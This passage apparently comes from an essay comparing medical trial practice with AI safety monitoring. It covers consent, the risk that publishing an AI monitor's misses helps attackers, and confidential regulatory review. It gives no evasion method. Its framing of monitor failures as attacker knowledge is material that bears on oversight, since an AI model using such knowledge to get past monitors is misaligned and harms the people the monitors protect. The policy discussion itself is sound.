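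The two practices also differ in consent. A drug trial mostly endangers people who agreed to take part, while a miss by an AI monitor may harm someone who has never used the system.

Medicine's openness is hard for AI companies to copy because publishing a monitor's misses can help attackers, whereas publishing a drug's side effects helps doctors avoid them and doesn't make the drug more dangerous. AI companies could more easily copy the regulator's review, which can cover confidential data without making all of it public.
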